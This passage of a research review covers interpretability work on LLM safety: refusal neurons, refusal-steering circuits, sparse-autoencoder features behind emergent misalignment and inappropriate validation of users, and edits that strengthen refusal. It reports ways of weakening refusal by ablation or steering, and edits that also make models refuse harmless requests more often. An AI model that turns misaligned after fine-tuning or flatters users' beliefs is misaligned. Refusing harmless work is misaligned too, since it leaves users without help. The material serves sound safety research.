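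| Model | Fall in stock phrases, first prompt set | Fall in judged refusals, first prompt set | Ratio, first set | Ratio, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 22.5 points | 21.0 points | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.5 points | 7.5 points | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 17.0 points | 8.0 points | 0.47 | 1.88 |

The neurons in Qwen3.5 9B mostly affected wording, as in the Qwen3 model that Liu and colleagues studied. In Gemma 4, the same neurons seemed to control wording on one set of prompts and the decision on the other. Testing on a single prompt set is therefore not enough to establish whether a neuron controls wording or the decision.

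Li and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to harmful images and found only zero to nine per model. Disabling these neurons often reduced refusals on images from the original dataset, but the effects mostly disappeared on new images. They conclude that visual safety is spread over many components. The result supports this for the parts of the language model they searched, but they didn't examine the image encoder.

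### Circuits for a refusal vector

*What Drives Representation Steering?* studies steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream to change how readily a model refuses. The study uses the steered and normal runs in place of clean and corrupted prompts. It applies EAP-IG to score edges at every position in the response where the two runs favour different next words, rather than relying on the first word alone. It varies the strength of the vector over ten steps instead of blending two prompts.

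Between 8% and 11% of the edges after the steering layer recovered 85% of the effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The remaining edges recovered almost nothing on their own. This is evidence that they don't contain a complete backup route, since such a route would have reproduced the effect.

In the Gemma and Llama models, vectors from three training methods acted through largely the same circuit, even though the vectors were not very similar. A circuit found with one vector worked well for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

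In the same study, holding all attention weights at their normal values made steering only 9% less effective on average, while holding the value vectors fixed made it 64% less effective. The steering vector therefore works mostly by changing what attention heads copy rather than where they attend.

These circuits explain what happens after someone adds a refusal vector, but not how a model recognises a harmful request, because much of that recognition may happen before the steering layer.

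### Features behind misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI reported using a sparse autoencoder to look for the features in GPT-4o whose activation rose most after this fine-tuning, and finding a "misaligned persona" feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features whose activation fell most, and finds several related to helpful assistants that are causally linked to good behaviour.

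Features that change a lot need not cause the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features with the largest rises and falls in four fine-tuned models. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like the structure of the prompt or conversation. Features for refusal and crisis response were among those that became less active.

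Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by their estimated effect on bad answers. They took a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned response to the same prompt. For each answer, they estimated how much its loss (the negative log-probability of the text) would rise if a feature's direction $d_i$ returned to its average level:

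$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation at a prompt token, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the loss. They averaged this over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's.

Suppose a feature is 2 units above average, and raising it by one unit lowers the misaligned answer's loss by 0.3 and raises the aligned answer's loss by 0.1. The feature scores 0.6 for the misaligned answer and −0.2 for the aligned one, a difference of 0.8. Both answers follow the same prompt, so $a$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The method therefore finds features already active in the prompt that favour the misaligned answer over the aligned one. It would miss a feature that becomes active only while the model is writing.

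Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference. They steered models with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new responses. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and its features had larger effects on average. The same was true in a second case, where they used 148 pairs of answers to study a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately.

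The feature that ranked first in both cases responded to emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. This is good evidence that the feature can produce both behaviours, but weaker evidence that it usually causes them, because strong steering can push a model into states it rarely reaches by itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that their single gradient can fail under saturation.

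The advantage of attribution over activation-based scores may extend beyond misalignment. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the estimated effect of removing a feature with the change implied by a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. In about a third of the selected cases from GPT-2 and Gemma models, the estimated effect was substantial but the probe implied little or no change. This is partly because a probe that reads only the last token misses features that act earlier in the text.

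### Strengthening and spreading safety behaviour

Researchers can also use the parts they locate to make models safer. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of their safety neurons to predict, before a model starts writing, whether its response will be harmful. The system can then refuse. The classifier can work even if the neurons don't cause the behaviour.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) instead strengthened three groups of components in six models: attention heads that attend to harmful words, attention heads that push the residual stream towards refusal, and neurons that do the same. They made the changes permanent, then generated new attacks against the edited models. The average share of safe responses rose from 43% to about 70%.

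In the detailed results, accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about 2 points on average, slightly more than the 1.7% given in the paper's summary. Five of the six models also refused harmless but suspicious-looking requests more often, with Mistral's refusal rate rising from 32% to 48%. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from refusing more often in general.

The improvement doesn't confirm the proposed circuit in every model. When Chu and colleagues replaced the detection heads' outputs on harmful prompts with their outputs on neutral prompts, this explained 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity in five models, but only 0.7% in Llama 3. Yet strengthening the selected heads raised Llama 3's safety rate from 77% to 98%. As with editing facts, successfully changing a model's behaviour is weak evidence about how the original model worked.

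*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a training method meant to make refusal depend on more than one mechanism. The method finds a direction in the residual stream that the model relies on to refuse, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. The next round finds another direction and blocks both. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse.

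In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, where each training round had blocked only the newest direction, the rate rose to 97%. Part of this difference is expected, because only the first model had learned to refuse with all ten directions blocked together. Tests with six kinds of attack on five models provide more independent evidence. The attacks' average success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods, though the difference from the best of these was not statistically significant.

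This method also made the models answer fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The share they answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 and from 98% to 92% in Llama 3.

Training of this kind should also make safety harder to locate, because redundant mechanisms get low scores when tested one at a time. If a small set of neurons has a large effect on refusal decisions, the model's safety may therefore depend on too few parts.
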